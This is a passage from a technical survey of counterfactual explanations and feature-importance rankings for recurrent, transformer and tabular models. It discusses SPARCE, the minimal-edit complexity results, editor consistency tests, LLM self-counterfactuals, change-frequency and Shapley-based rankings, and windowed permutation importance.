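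The SPARCE experiments used three datasets: recordings of people catching a ball (60 time steps and 20 channels, two of which had to stay fixed), smartphone motion data (100 steps, 12 channels), and synthetic data (50 steps, 50 channels). The three competing methods, an iterative search modelled on Wachter and colleagues' method and two trained generators, changed 100% of the editable entries on every dataset. SPARCE changed 27% on the catching data, 22% on the motion data and 30% on the synthetic data. The comparison with the iterative search is weak because its edits often missed the target class and almost never reached it on the synthetic data, whereas the two generators reached it nearly every time.

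Lang and colleagues introduce the problem with an example in which the spread-out edit has the smaller total change, so a penalty on total size would favour it. In their results, however, SPARCE's edits had a smaller total change as well, with an average absolute change of 0.22 per entry on the motion data against 0.33 for the closest competitor. The penalty on the number of changes was not decisive either, since SPARCE still changed only 22% of entries on the motion data with that penalty and the one on jumps switched off.

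Most of the difference came from the last layer of the generator. SPARCE computes each change as the difference between two outputs whose negative values are set to zero, so it can easily produce a change of exactly zero, which an ordinary output layer almost never does. As the first section described, penalising absolute changes leaves most features untouched at the exact minimum, but a generator that almost never outputs zero doesn't reach that minimum.

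In the motion data, the share of entries changed rose from 22% for edits towards walking upstairs to 45% for edits towards jogging. Even 22% is about 264 entries per sequence, and Lang and colleagues did not test how many of these changes were necessary. In the synthetic data they knew which block of entries carried the class, and SPARCE's changes overlapped with that block much better than its competitors' did, but a change inside the block can also be unneeded. The generators were LSTMs, but the paper describes the explained classifier only as a sequence model with a single output, so we cannot tell from these figures how LSTM classifiers in particular behave.

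### Undoing changes one at a time

The usual way to remove unnecessary changes from a valid edit is to restore the changed entries to their original values one at a time. If the prediction stays flipped, the entry keeps its original value. Otherwise, the change goes back in. The passes repeat until restoring any one of the remaining changes would undo the flip. One pass over 264 changes takes 264 runs of the model, which is little compute for most recurrent networks. This procedure would have removed the superfluous p from the SEDC example.

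Lang and colleagues describe a quicker version, by Mothilal and colleagues, that undoes the smallest changes first and stops when the prediction reverts. It never tests the remaining larger changes, which can be unnecessary if the model barely uses those features.

The order in which the repair restores channels affects the result. Suppose a search on the small network has switched off a_3, b_2 and b_3. If the repair restores a_3 first, the prediction stays flipped and the repair ends with b_2 and b_3 switched off. If it restores b_2 and then b_3, it ends with only a_3 switched off. Both edits are irreducible, but they switch off different channels.

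The repair does guarantee an irreducible edit if restoring an entry never moves the score away from its original side of the threshold, whatever the other entries are. Then, if part of the edit is valid on its own, adding more of the edit's changes can't undo the flip. Restoring a change outside that part therefore keeps the prediction flipped, and the repair will find it. Deletions in the small network meet this condition because all the weights are positive. An LSTM may not meet it, because a change at one step can alter the gates and reverse the effect of a change at another.

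The simplest counterexample is parity, the question of whether a sequence contains an odd number of ones. A recurrent network can answer it with a single number as its state:

h_t = |h_(t-1) − x_t|, with h_0 = 0

Each 1 in the sequence switches the state between 0 and 1, and each 0 leaves it unchanged. For the input 000, the final state is 0. Changing all three bits gives 111, whose states are 1, 0 and 1, so the prediction flips. Restoring any one bit leaves two ones, and the prediction reverts. The repair, which tries undoing changes one at a time, therefore keeps all three, even though changing only the first bit, to give 100, would have flipped the prediction.

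Parity is an artificial task, but a network that processes text may also need to track an on-off state, such as whether a quotation is open. Each quotation mark switches this state in the same way.

Restoring two bits at a time would solve the parity case, but that check can still fail on a similar network. If the network predicts class 1 when the number of ones has remainder 1 after division by four, and the input starts with a multiple of four, changing five zeros to ones flips the prediction, and so does changing just one. Restoring one, two or three of the five bits undoes the flip, so only a check that restores four at once finds the shorter edit. Confirming that an edit of k changes is irreducible may require testing all 2^k − 2 smaller parts, which takes 1,022 runs for ten changes and more than a billion for thirty. Even this complete check can't find a smallest edit made of entries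 that the original edit didn't change.

### How hard it is to find the smallest edit

In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) asked whether changing at most k entries of a binary input can flip a two-class model's prediction. This problem is NP-complete for feed-forward networks with ReLU units, which output max(0, z) for an input z, even when the network has only a few layers. Anyone can quickly check a proposed edit by running the network. But no known method always finds a smallest edit in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the network and its input, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

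Finding the fewest changes that flip the prediction is easy for a perceptron, which compares a weighted sum of its inputs with a threshold. If the model predicts class 1, Barceló and colleagues calculate how much each possible change would lower the sum, then make the changes with the largest effect first until the prediction flips. The same method applies to the small recurrent network because it computes a weighted sum of its six entries. For the input in the table, switching off a_3 lowers the sum most and is enough by itself to flip the prediction.

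The theorem is about feed-forward networks, but we can extend it to recurrent networks with ReLU units. Such a network can store the entries as they arrive and then compute one layer of a feed-forward network at each further step. An efficient method for all ReLU recurrent networks would therefore also solve the feed-forward problem. The LSTM uses different activation functions, so this argument does not cover it without further work.

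These results describe the worst case, a focus that Barceló and colleagues list as a limitation of their analysis. For most inputs to a trained network, a short edit may be easy to find. But when a search returns ten changes, we can't generally assume that nine would not have been enough.

### Exact search at small scale

If the smallest flipping edit changes only a few entries, trying all edits in order of size will find it. A hospital record with 240 entries and one possible replacement for each has 240 edits of one entry, 28,680 of two and about 2.3 million of three. A small recurrent network can process that many sequences. If none of them flips the prediction, a flipping edit must change at least four entries, which is useful to know even if the search stops there. Testing all edits of four entries would take another 135 million runs. Trying every set of whole channels in the record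 takes only 31 runs.

Such a result holds only for the replacement values that were tried. Measurements can take any value in a range, so a verifier calculates limits on the model's output over the whole range. In the small network, suppose b_1 and b_2 may take any value between 0 and 1 while the other entries stay fixed. Then h_1 lies between 0 and 1, h_2 between 0 and 1.5, and h_3 between 3 and 3.75. No values of these two entries can bring h_3 below 2.5, so every valid edit must change at least one other entry. With gates and many hidden units, the calculated limits can become much wider than the range of values the network can reach, and the calculation may prove nothing.

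An exact answer is also within reach when a finite automaton can describe the network's behaviour. An automaton reads symbols one at a time and moves between a fixed number of states. It is possible to extract one from a recurrent network by grouping similar hidden states and recording which group follows which after each symbol. Let c_t(s) be the fewest changes to the first t symbols that bring the automaton to state s. Then

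c_t(s) = min over (r, z) of [c_(t-1)(r) + cost(z, x_t)]

where r is a previous state, z is a symbol that leads from r to s, and the cost is 0 if z equals the original symbol x_t and 1 otherwise. The smallest edit is the lowest value of c after the last symbol among the states that belong to the other class. With 48 steps, 20 states and 10 symbols, the calculation takes only 9,600 comparisons, although there are 10^48 possible sequences.

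For parity and the input 000, the minimum number of changes needed to reach the odd state is one after every step, so the method finds the one-bit edit that the repeated undo missed. Barceló and colleagues prove a closely related result, that the smallest edit is easy to find for free binary decision diagrams, a generalisation of decision trees in which no path tests the same input twice. An automaton that reads a binary sequence of fixed length unrolls into such a diagram, because it reads each position once.

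The calculation finds the smallest edit that flips the automaton's output, but the automaton may differ from the network. Running the network on the edited sequence shows whether the edit flips the network's output too. Showing that it is also the smallest such edit for the network would require knowing that the network and automaton agree on every sequence with fewer changes.

### Feeding edited texts back to the editor

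Without an exact answer, researchers need another way to show that a search has missed a shorter edit. Filandrianos, Dervakos and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactuals of Counterfactuals*, use the original text as a reference. Suppose an editor turns text A into text B and thereby flips the prediction. They give B to the same editor, which returns a third text, C. A is known to lie on the other side of the decision boundary, so an editor that found smallest edits would never go further from B than the distance back to A. They define the inconsistency of the editor as

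max(0, d(B, C) − d(A, B))

where d is the smallest number of words that one has to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other. A positive value proves that a shorter edit of B existed. The original text is also a fair comparison for editors that aim for fluent language, since it is a real text.

Filandrianos and colleagues tested three editors by repeatedly feeding each editor's output back into it. MiCE masks parts of a text and fills them in with a language model until the classifier's prediction changes. Polyjuice rewrites texts without using the classifier. TextFooler replaces influential words with synonyms. The experiment used 500 film reviews, averaging 204 tokens each, and about 7,000 newsgroup posts on 20 topics. The classifiers were RoBERTa-large transformers.

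| Editor | Reviews: flips at first attempt | Reviews: inconsistency, one feedback step | Reviews: inconsistency, nine-step average | Newsgroups: inconsistency, one feedback step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiCE | 100% | 0.86 words | 4.73 words | 11.11 words |
| Polyjuice | 87% | 6.21 words | 2.22 words | 0.99 words |
| TextFooler | 62% | 0.01 words | 0.49 words | 0.04 words |

MiCE's result of 0.86 words on film reviews is the easiest to interpret, because all of its first edits flipped the prediction. When an edit fails to flip the prediction, A and B belong to the same class and A is no longer a valid counterfactual for B, so a positive value doesn't show that there were unnecessary changes. This applies to 13% of Polyjuice's first edits and 38% of TextFooler's. The newsgroup figure for MiCE is also hard to interpret, because MiCE aims for a particular class, which with 20 topics need not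 be the class of the original text. Filandrianos and colleagues suspect that this explains much of the high value.

The first feedback step can miss many unneeded changes, because returning to the original class often takes only a few changes. With MiCE, the return was short, but the next edit away from the original class was on average about 11 words longer than the return. Filandrianos and colleagues suggest that remnants of the original review made the return easier. In the small network, the reducible edit of b_1, b_2 and b_3 ends at h_3 = 2, and switching b_2 back on is enough to return to class 1. Because the return takes one change instead of three, the inconsistency is zero even though the first edit contained an unneeded change.

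A low score can therefore come from an editor that makes needless changes in both directions, so TextFooler's near-zero values do not show that its edits were the smallest. Polyjuice's problem was more visible, as it erased more than 70% of the text in 83% of its edits to film reviews in the first two rounds.

### Counterfactuals that language models write themselves

Measuring an edit's full excess requires knowing the smallest edit that flips the prediction. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) made this possible by using tasks small enough to list every possible input. In one task, a language model predicted from a person's age and education whether they earned more than $50,000 a year (1,920 combinations). The others, with four features each, concerned house prices (1,600 combinations) and heart disease (1,936).

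Each of seven language models first gave a prediction for every combination of feature values, then had to revise an input so that its prediction would flip. Mayne and colleagues submitted the revised input in a new conversation to see whether the prediction changed. Because they already had the model's prediction for every combination, they could look up the closest input that flipped it. They measured closeness by Gower's distance, which divides each feature's change by the feature's range and averages the results, giving a value from 0 to 1. The excess distance is the distance from the original input to the model's revision, minus the distance from the original to the closest input that flipped the prediction.

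When the models could give any counterfactual, their edits usually flipped the prediction but were far larger than needed. OpenAI's o3 flipped its prediction every time, yet its average excess distance was 0.16 for income, 0.42 for house prices and 0.50 for heart disease. When the task was to raise a predicted house price above $1.5 million, o3 gave the largest house in the dataset, with all four features at their maximum, in 46% of cases. Across all models and tasks, only 2.9% of the counterfactuals were the closest possible.

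Asking models for the smallest change lowered the average share of valid edits on the income task from 97% to 36%. The valid edits were much closer to the boundary, with excess distances of 0.01 to 0.02 for o3. But only 14.9% of all counterfactuals were the closest possible, and no model exceeded 32% on any task.

Mayne and colleagues looked for simpler explanations for the models' failures. When they reworded the income task in 50 ways, 91.4% of Llama 3.3 70B's invalid edits stayed invalid under every wording, so an unstable decision boundary was not the main cause. Poor arithmetic was not the cause for o3 either, since it always picked the closest of four inputs in a separate test. In 30 reasoning traces from a DeepSeek-R1 model, they found no attempt to predict the model's own response to the edited input. Explicitly instructing the model to make this prediction raised its share of valid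 edits only from 21% to 23%. All seven models date from 2024 or the first half of 2025, and newer ones may do better.

Excess distance measures the size of a change, so it doesn't directly show how many features an edit changes unnecessarily. An edit that raises only the floor area, but by far too much, has a large excess distance even though it changes only one feature. By contrast, choosing the largest house in the dataset changes every feature that is not already at its maximum.

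Neither study tested a recurrent network. Their numbers also depend on how each editor or language model proposes changes, so they don't estimate how much unneeded change a gradient or substitution search would make on an LSTM. Both designs would still work on an LSTM. One that reads twelve binary steps has only 4,096 possible inputs, few enough to find every smallest edit and compare it with what the search returns. For longer sequences, feeding each edited series back into the search would reveal some of the cases where a smaller edit existed.

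## How is a ranking made from counterfactuals, and does it match other rankings?

The simplest way to turn counterfactuals into a ranking is to count how often each feature changes across them. This ranking often differs from those of other importance methods, and two counterfactual generators can rank the same model's features differently. Almost all direct comparisons used models of tabular data or, for text, transformers, so extending their findings to recurrent networks requires some inference.

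### Counting changes

Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, generate n counterfactuals for an input x and give feature j the score

s_j(x) = (1/n)·Σ_k 1[x′_(k,j) ≠ x_j]

The indicator 1[…] equals 1 if the k-th counterfactual changed feature j and 0 if it did not. The score is the change frequency, the share of counterfactuals in which the feature changed. Averaging it over N inputs gives a global score:

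S_j = (1/N)·Σ_i s_j(x_i)

The same formula works for a sequence, where j can be an entry or a channel. If j is a channel, the analyst also needs a rule for when it counts as changed, for example when any of its entries has changed.

With one counterfactual per input, every local score is 0 or 1, so Mothilal and colleagues request up to eight. They obtain them in two ways. One is to repeat the search of Wachter and colleagues from random starting points. The other is DiCE, a generator that looks for a whole set of counterfactuals at once by minimising

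average prediction loss + λ_1·(average distance) − λ_2·(diversity)

The diversity term rewards sets of counterfactuals whose members differ from one another. Without it, a search may return the same edit several times. The term spreads the changes over more features, including some that a search for a single edit would not change.

The small recurrent network from the earlier sections shows how much the scores depend on which counterfactuals are counted. For the input a = (0, 0, 1), b = (1, 1, 1), only two of the 28 valid edits are irreducible: switching off a_3, and switching off b_2 and b_3 together.

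| Counterfactuals counted | a_1 | a_2 | a_3 | b_1 | b_2 | b_3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The smallest edit | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Both irreducible edits | 0% | 0% | 50% | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| All 28 valid edits | 43% | 36% | 93% | 50% | 57% | 64% |

If the generator returns only the smallest edit, channel a scores 100% and channel b scores zero. In the other two cases the channels tie. The last row also gives a_1 and a_2 sizeable scores, although switching either of them on raises h_3 and so works against the flip. These changes appear because switching off a_3 lowers h_3 so far that the prediction stays flipped despite many needless changes.

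### What the count leaves out

Change frequency does not measure the size of a change. Mothilal and colleagues illustrate this with a model that predicts class 1 if 0.45x_1 + 0.1x_2 is at least 0.5. At the input x_1 = x_2 = 1, lowering x_1 by 0.12 flips the prediction, while x_2 has to fall by more than 0.5. DiCE nevertheless gave the two features almost equal scores, 0.975 and 0.967. At least 94% of the counterfactuals must therefore have changed both features, although changing either one could have been enough.

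The count also doesn't show which features changed together. In the middle row of the table, a_3, b_2 and b_3 all score 50%, even though a_3 can flip the prediction alone while b_2 and b_3 have to change together. Three features that always changed one at a time, or always all together, could also have equal scores.

Some sequence methods alter every time step slightly, as three of the four generators in the comparison by Lang and colleagues did. Every editable entry then gets a score of 1, so there is no ranking unless the analyst sets a threshold for what counts as a change.

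The average over a dataset covers only inputs for which the generator found a counterfactual. If it fails on certain inputs, such as those far from the decision boundary, the ranking does not reflect the features that matter for them. Averaging entry by entry also assumes that each position, such as hour 3, means the same thing in every sequence. This may be reasonable for patients whose records start at admission, but it makes little sense for the third word of a review.

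### Necessity and sufficiency

To find out what such scores measure, Mothilal and colleagues borrow two ideas from the theory of actual causation, which concerns the causes of a particular event. The necessity of a feature value is how often changing that feature alone changes the prediction. Its sufficiency is how often the prediction survives when the feature stays fixed and the others vary. With y* for the original prediction and a for the feature's original value, the definitions are

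necessity = P(changing x_j alone gives y ≠ y* | x_j = a, y = y*)

sufficiency = P(y = y* | x_j held at a)

A feature can be sufficient for an output without being necessary for it, and vice versa. Suppose an alarm goes off if either of two sensors detects smoke. When both detect smoke, each is sufficient to set off the alarm, but neither is necessary.

Computing these probabilities exactly would require trying far too many inputs, so Mothilal and colleagues use a counterfactual generator. To measure necessity, they allow it to change only feature j and request n counterfactuals for each of N instances:

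necessity = (unique valid counterfactuals found) / (n·N)

The sufficiency of feature j is the share of requested counterfactuals found with all features free minus the share found with feature j fixed. If the generator finds 100% with all features free and 80% with feature j fixed, the sufficiency of feature j is 20%.

They applied these measures to the features that LIME and SHAP ranked highest. LIME fits a linear model to the predictions for random variations of an input, and SHAP approximates Shapley values. The experiment used 200 test instances from each of three tabular datasets: Adult-Income (8 features), for predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000; LendingClub (8 features), for predicting loan repayment; and German-Credit (20 features), for predicting credit risk.

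In German-Credit, none of the top three features reached a necessity of 50%, and values were often below 30%. When the generator could change all the features outside the top three, it found almost 100% of the requested counterfactuals. The pattern in Adult-Income was similar but weaker. In both datasets, holding any one of the top three features fixed barely hindered the search, so each feature's sufficiency was close to zero.

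This is good evidence that a high LIME or SHAP rank does not mean that changing the feature will flip the prediction. It is weaker evidence that the lower-ranked features matter more, because the comparison is between one feature and 17. Mothilal and colleagues acknowledge that the number of features in German-Credit probably contributed to the gap. Necessity rose when they allowed the top three features to change together, but it stayed below 100% when they requested more than one counterfactual per instance.

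Requiring unique counterfactuals also limits the necessity of a single feature. A feature with two possible values has only one alternative, so changing it alone can produce at most one of eight requested counterfactuals, a necessity of 12.5%, even if the change always flips the prediction. In LendingClub, the dominant feature is a loan grade with seven levels. Changing it alone almost always produced the first requested counterfactual, but its necessity fell as the number requested rose. The limit explains part of this fall, because the six alternative grades can produce at most 75% of eight counterfactuals.

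Measured sufficiency also depends on the method used to generate counterfactuals. In LendingClub, the top feature's sufficiency was below 20% with DiCE, but higher with the repeated search of Wachter and colleagues when several counterfactuals were requested. The repeated search had trouble finding several different counterfactuals, and if a search fails while the feature is held fixed, the formula counts that failure as evidence that the feature is sufficient.

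### Agreement with LIME and SHAP

Mothilal and colleagues also compared DiCE's global change-frequency scores with average absolute LIME and SHAP scores. On German-Credit, the DiCE scores' correlation with either method stayed below 0.25 however many counterfactuals they requested, and it could become negative as the number grew. DiCE's top two features, the number of existing credits and the number of people the applicant has to support, ranked 13th and 18th under LIME.

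These two features came first and second in 98% of the test instances. This may be because the model is sensitive to them, or because the distance measure counts changes to them as small. The frequencies alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

The ranking seems to depend on how the counterfactuals are generated. On German-Credit, the repeated search's top feature ranked 16th in LIME and was not in DiCE's top two. The repeated search's scores agreed less with DiCE's than with those of LIME and SHAP. Both counterfactual methods used the same model and test instances, so the difference came from the search. By contrast, lowering DiCE's diversity weight from 1 to 0.25 made little difference, and the scores still correlated above 0.96.

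The methods agreed much more closely on LendingClub. LIME gave the loan grade the highest score in 98% of instances and SHAP in 73%, and both counterfactual methods also ranked it as important. When one feature dominates a model, different definitions of importance are likely to identify it as important, so the close match here is weak evidence that the methods would agree on a model that relies on many features.

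A change-frequency score is thus at best an estimate of necessity under one generator, and it depends on that generator's distance measure, diversity term and permitted changes. The estimate is rough when edits change several features at once. In the small network, for example, changing b_3 alone does not flip the prediction for the input above, so b_3 has zero necessity, but it appears in one of the two irreducible edits.

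SHAP scores also depend on the choice of background dataset, because SHAP treats a feature as absent by replacing its value with values from that dataset. Mothilal and colleagues used a single background instance made of the median feature values, because a larger background would have been slow, and they warn that this choice can limit SHAP's strength. In the two-feature example above, the SHAP scores for x_1 and x_2 were 1.0 and 0.0 with the median background, but 0.69 and 0.28 with the full training data. Some of the disagreement between SHAP and the counterfactual rankings may therefore come from using the median background.

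### A hospital model with 222 features

The paper's last experiment used a neural network with two hidden layers that predicts whether an emergency patient will be admitted to hospital. The network reads one fixed row of data per patient, not a sequence. Each row contains 13 triage features, which describe the severity of the patient's condition, 9 demographic features, and 200 yes-or-no features for the patient's complaints.

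DiCE ranked the triage and demographic features above the complaints on average, while LIME ranked those features lower. SHAP gave most of the complaints scores near zero. An auditor using only LIME might conclude that race, gender and the other demographic features play a small role, even though the DiCE and SHAP results show that changing them can alter a prediction.

LIME and SHAP, which had agreed well on the small datasets, were almost uncorrelated here. LIME's ranking did not follow necessity either. Changing only the third-ranked feature produced almost twice as many counterfactuals as changing only the first or only the second. In about 26% of instances, the third-ranked feature was the severity level assigned by the triage nurse.

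DiCE also performed worse on this model. It found 99% of the requested counterfactuals when asked for one per patient but only 68% when asked for eight, and it found all eight for only 53 of the 200 patients. A search over the 240 individual entries of the hospital record in the first section would involve a similar number of features, and entries from neighbouring hours are also strongly dependent on each other.

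### Dividing the credit within one edit

Change frequency counts every changed feature equally. Meulemeester and colleagues instead divide the counterfactual's change in the model's score among the changed features, and call each feature's share its Counterfactual Feature Importance. They offer two ways to compute it for a finished counterfactual, and both work with any generator.

The greedy version makes changes in the same order as SEDC. At each step, it picks the change that moves the score furthest towards the other class and credits the changed feature with that movement. The number of model runs grows with the square of the number of changes, but a feature's credit depends on which changes came before it.

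CounterShapley averages over all possible orders. For an edit of K changes, feature i receives

φ_i = Σ_V [|V|!·(K − |V| − 1)!/K!]·(M(V ∪ {i}) − M(V))

V runs over all sets of the other changes, and M(V) is the model's score after the changes in V. The factor in square brackets is the share of orders in which exactly the changes in V come before i. The credits add up to the difference in score between the counterfactual and the original. For the credit card applicant in the previous section, the higher salary gets 53.3% of the increase in score and the higher age 46.7%.

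CounterShapley needs the model's score for every combination of changes. With K changes, that takes 2^K runs, which is infeasible for sequence edits as long as those of Lang and colleagues. On a recurrent network, an analyst would have to group entries into channels or windows, or sample only some of the orders in which the changes can be applied.

The alarm model from the previous section, which goes off when p + 3·max(q, r) is at least 2, shows how the refinements differ. All three readings were 1, and the search deleted all three, although it didn't need to delete p.

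| Score for the edit | p | q | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change frequency | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Greedy share of the fall in score | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| CounterShapley share of the fall in score | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Shapley value of the yes-or-no decision | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Restoring one reading brings the alarm back | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The greedy version credits r with all of the last three points only because it deleted q first. CounterShapley gives these two interchangeable readings equal credit. Dividing up the score does not identify unnecessary changes, though. Both methods credit p because deleting it lowers the score, even though the prediction would have flipped without that deletion.

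Meulemeester and colleagues tested CounterShapley on tabular models with known structure. One was a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, trained on three informative features and three random ones. The informative features received a non-zero score in 84%, 36% and 31% of explanations, and the random ones in 3% to 7%. Since unchanged features score zero, these percentages are close to how often each feature was changed. Counting changes can therefore separate useful features from noise when the generator makes few changes and the data are simple.

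### When the count equals a Shapley value

Albini, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *On the Connection between Game-Theoretic Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations*, work out when change frequency agrees with Shapley values, which requires two adjustments. They compute the Shapley values from the model's yes-or-no decision instead of its score, using the counterfactuals as background data. They also split the credit for each counterfactual equally among the features it changes, so if four features change, each gets 1/4 instead of 1.

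Albini and colleagues prove that the two scores are equal if every counterfactual is irreducible, meaning that no smaller part of its edit is valid. With a single irreducible edit of c changes, the decision flips only once all c changes are in place. The changes are therefore equally necessary, and each receives a Shapley value of 1/c, the same value that the adjusted count gives it. Averaging over many counterfactuals preserves the equality. Albini and colleagues describe their condition as making the fewest changes, but their formal definition requires only irreducibility, so a different valid edit could make fewer changes.

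The proof makes no assumption about the type of model, so it covers recurrent networks, with entries or channels as features. But its condition is hard to confirm for long edits, as the previous section showed.

If the edits contain unneeded changes, the equality can fail badly. In one example from Albini and colleagues, a counterfactual makes five changes. The first could flip the decision alone, the second could flip it together with the third or the fourth, and the fifth has no effect. The adjusted count gives each change 1/5, while the Shapley values are 7/12, 3/12, 1/12, 1/12 and 0.

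Albini and colleagues also measured the effect using XGBoost models, which are ensembles of decision trees, on three tabular datasets. They took the 100 nearest suitable data points as counterfactuals for an input and ranked the features by how often they changed. They then removed unneeded changes to make each counterfactual irreducible and ranked the features again. The rank correlation between the two rankings, where 1 means an identical order and 0 no relation, ranged from 0.03 to 0.77 across the datasets. Dividing by the number of changes hardly changed the ranking, with correlations of 0.97 to 0.99. Removing unneeded changes therefore matters far more than normalisation when building a ranking.

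Even when every edit is irreducible, the scores depend on which counterfactuals the generator returns, because the theorem compares two scores computed from the same set. In the small network, two sets of counterfactuals both satisfy the theorem but give different adjusted counts. If the generator returns only the smallest edit, a_3 receives all the credit. If it returns both irreducible edits equally often, a_3 receives 1/2 and b_2 and b_3 receive 1/4 each.

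### Counting near the decision boundary

BoCSoR, the method Alfeo, Cimino and Gagliardi present in *Matching the expert's knowledge via a counterfactual-based feature importance measure*, checks whether a feature's change was needed before counting it. It uses only instances close to the decision boundary, identified by their short distance to an instance of another class. From each one, it moves in small steps towards the nearest neighbours in the other class and takes the closest point where the prediction flips. It then restores the features to their original values one at a time. A feature counts as relevant if restoring it alone brings back the original prediction, and its global score is how often this happens.

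The last row of the alarm table follows this rule. The rule correctly gives p a score of zero, but it can miss features when an edit contains more than one way to flip the prediction. If an edit of the small network switches off a_3, b_2 and b_3, restoring any one of them leaves the prediction flipped. All three would then score zero, even though the prediction flipped only because they were switched off.

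Alfeo and colleagues compared the counterfactual rankings with those of SHAP and permutation importance, using five tabular datasets and feed-forward networks. Their similarity coefficient gives more weight to disagreements near the top of a ranking and equals 1 for identical rankings.

| Dataset | Features | Similarity to permutation importance | Similarity to SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penbased | 16 | 0.59 | 0.82 |
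| Satimage | 36 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Segment | 19 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Letter | 16 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Zoo | 16 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

Two random orders of 16 features score about 0.52 on average under the coefficient's formula, so the 0.59 for Penbased is little better than chance. The values above 0.9 show real agreement. Counterfactual counts can match permutation importance closely on some tabular models and hardly at all on others.

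In another test, experts at a manufacturer of tissue-paper machines rated how important each production feature should be. BoCSoR's ranking matched their ratings better than SHAP's in most settings. But a network may rely on features that the experts consider unimportant, so this agreement doesn't establish that the ranking reflects what the network uses.

### From edited words to a global ranking

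Because text has no fixed columns to count, *Enhancing textual counterfactual explanation intelligibility through Counterfactual Feature Importance* (Bhan, Chesneau and colleagues, 2023) ranks pairs of words, such as "good" replaced by "bad". It first scores each replacement within a single counterfactual, using one of two methods. One method adds up the classifier's gradients along a straight line from the original word's numerical representation to that of its replacement. The other uses the search history of TIGTEC, a generator that replaces words one by one. A replacement's score is then how much it lowered the objective TIGTEC minimizes, which combines the probability of the target class with the distance in meaning from the original text.

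The global score of a pair (t_1, t_2) is the sum of its local scores over the whole collection of texts:

G(t_1, t_2) = Σ_x Σ_i h_i(x)·1[word i changed from t_1 to t_2]

Here h_i(x) is the local score of the replacement at position i. Bhan and colleagues chose a sum instead of an average because they consider frequent replacements more informative about the classifier. A pair that is common in the texts can therefore rank highly even if each replacement has only a moderate effect.

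They tested the scores on DistilBERT models, which are transformers, with 982 counterfactuals for film reviews and 419 for film synopses. In the reviews, the highest-ranked pairs included best and worst, good and bad, and liked and hated, which is plausible for a sentiment classifier. But the two local scores often disagreed about which replacements in the same counterfactual mattered. Their rank correlation was only 0.26 for the reviews and 0.42 for the synopses. In one synopsis with nine replacements, the two scores agreed on the rank of only four.

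The TIGTEC score depends on the order of the replacements, like the greedy score above. It also includes the distance in meaning, so a low score may mean that the replacement was too far in meaning from the original word, not that it had little effect on the classifier. The generator also affects the global ranking. In these experiments, TIGTEC used attention weights to choose which words to replace and a language model to propose the new ones. A pair that TIGTEC never tries can't appear in the ranking, even if it would have a large effect on the classifier.

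### Joining the two kinds of explanation for sequences

Two recent methods for sequences combine counterfactuals with a search for important inputs from the start. *Learning Marked Temporal Point Process Explanations based on Counterfactual and Factual Reasoning* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2025) explains neural networks that use past events to predict the time and type of the next event, such as an earthquake. The method selects the smallest set of past events that meets two conditions. The model must predict much worse without the selected events (the counterfactual condition), and almost as well with only those events as with the full history (the factual condition).

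They measure prediction quality by perplexity, which is lower for better predictions. If H is the full history, D the selected events and R the rest, the conditions are

perplexity(R) ≥ perplexity(H)/ε_R and perplexity(D) ≤ perplexity(H)/ε_D

with default values of 0.5 or 0.6 for ε_R and 0.9 for ε_D. If the perplexity is 9 with the full history and ε_R is 0.5, it has to reach at least 18 without the selected events and stay at or below 10 with only those events.

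The two conditions apply necessity and sufficiency to a whole set of events instead of one feature at a time. Liu and colleagues found that when either condition is used alone, the model can predict worse from the selected events than from the events left out. A counterfactual search over event histories can thus return a set whose removal hurts the prediction, even though the remaining events are more informative. Their method treats the explained model as a black box, so it could be applied to a recurrent network. It returns a set of events for one history, so a global ranking would again require counting across many such sets.

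Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations*, take a different approach with TimeX++. An information bottleneck keeps as little of the input as possible while preserving what is needed for the prediction. TimeX++ learns a mask M that is 1 for the entries it keeps and 0 for the others, and then restricts the counterfactual to the same entries:

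x′ = x + M ⊙ E

where E is a learned matrix of changes. Entries outside the mask stay as they were, which is meant to prevent the search from flipping the prediction with meaningless noise. The agreement between the important entries and the edited ones is then a design choice. It can't show whether an unrestricted counterfactual search would have found the same entries.

Zheng and colleagues tested TimeX++ on transformer classifiers. On single-channel electrocardiograms, its mask selected about 8% of the entries, while CoMTE, which replaces whole channels, changed all of them. The average absolute change over the whole series was similar (0.25 for TimeX++ and 0.28 for CoMTE), but only 85% of the TimeX++ edits reached the target class, compared with all of CoMTE's. If time steps were ranked by counting changed entries, CoMTE would give them all the same score, while TimeX++ could produce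 a detailed ranking for the same classifier and recordings.

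## How is a sequence model's dependence on a feature measured over a whole dataset?

Dataset-wide measures replace a feature's values in every instance and record how much worse the model's predictions become. They don't require a search for an edit that flips the prediction, whereas change frequency, the count described in the previous section, depends on which edits such a search returns. The analyst still has to choose how much of a channel to replace at once and what to replace it with, and both choices can change the ranking of features.

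### From a column to a window

For a table with M instances, Sood and Craven write the permutation importance of feature j as

I(j) = (1/|P|)·Σ_π (1/M)·Σ_i [L(y_i, f(x_i^(j←π(i)))) − L(y_i, f(x_i))]

Each π is a random reshuffling that assigns a donor π(i) to every instance i, and P is the set of reshufflings. x_i^(j←π(i)) is instance i with the donor's value of feature j. L is the loss, which measures how far a prediction is from the true outcome. If the average loss rises from 4 to 7 when heart rates are shuffled among patients, heart rate's importance score is 3.

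For a sequence model, the donor supplies steps k_1 to k_2 of channel j, and everything else stays in place:

I(j, [k_1, k_2]) = (1/|P|)·Σ_π (1/M)·Σ_i [L(y_i, f(x_i^(j,[k_1,k_2]←π(i)))) − L(y_i, f(x_i))]

This is the score of the whole channel when k_1 = 1 and k_2 is the sequence length, and the score of one entry when k_1 = k_2.

### Why single entries score too low

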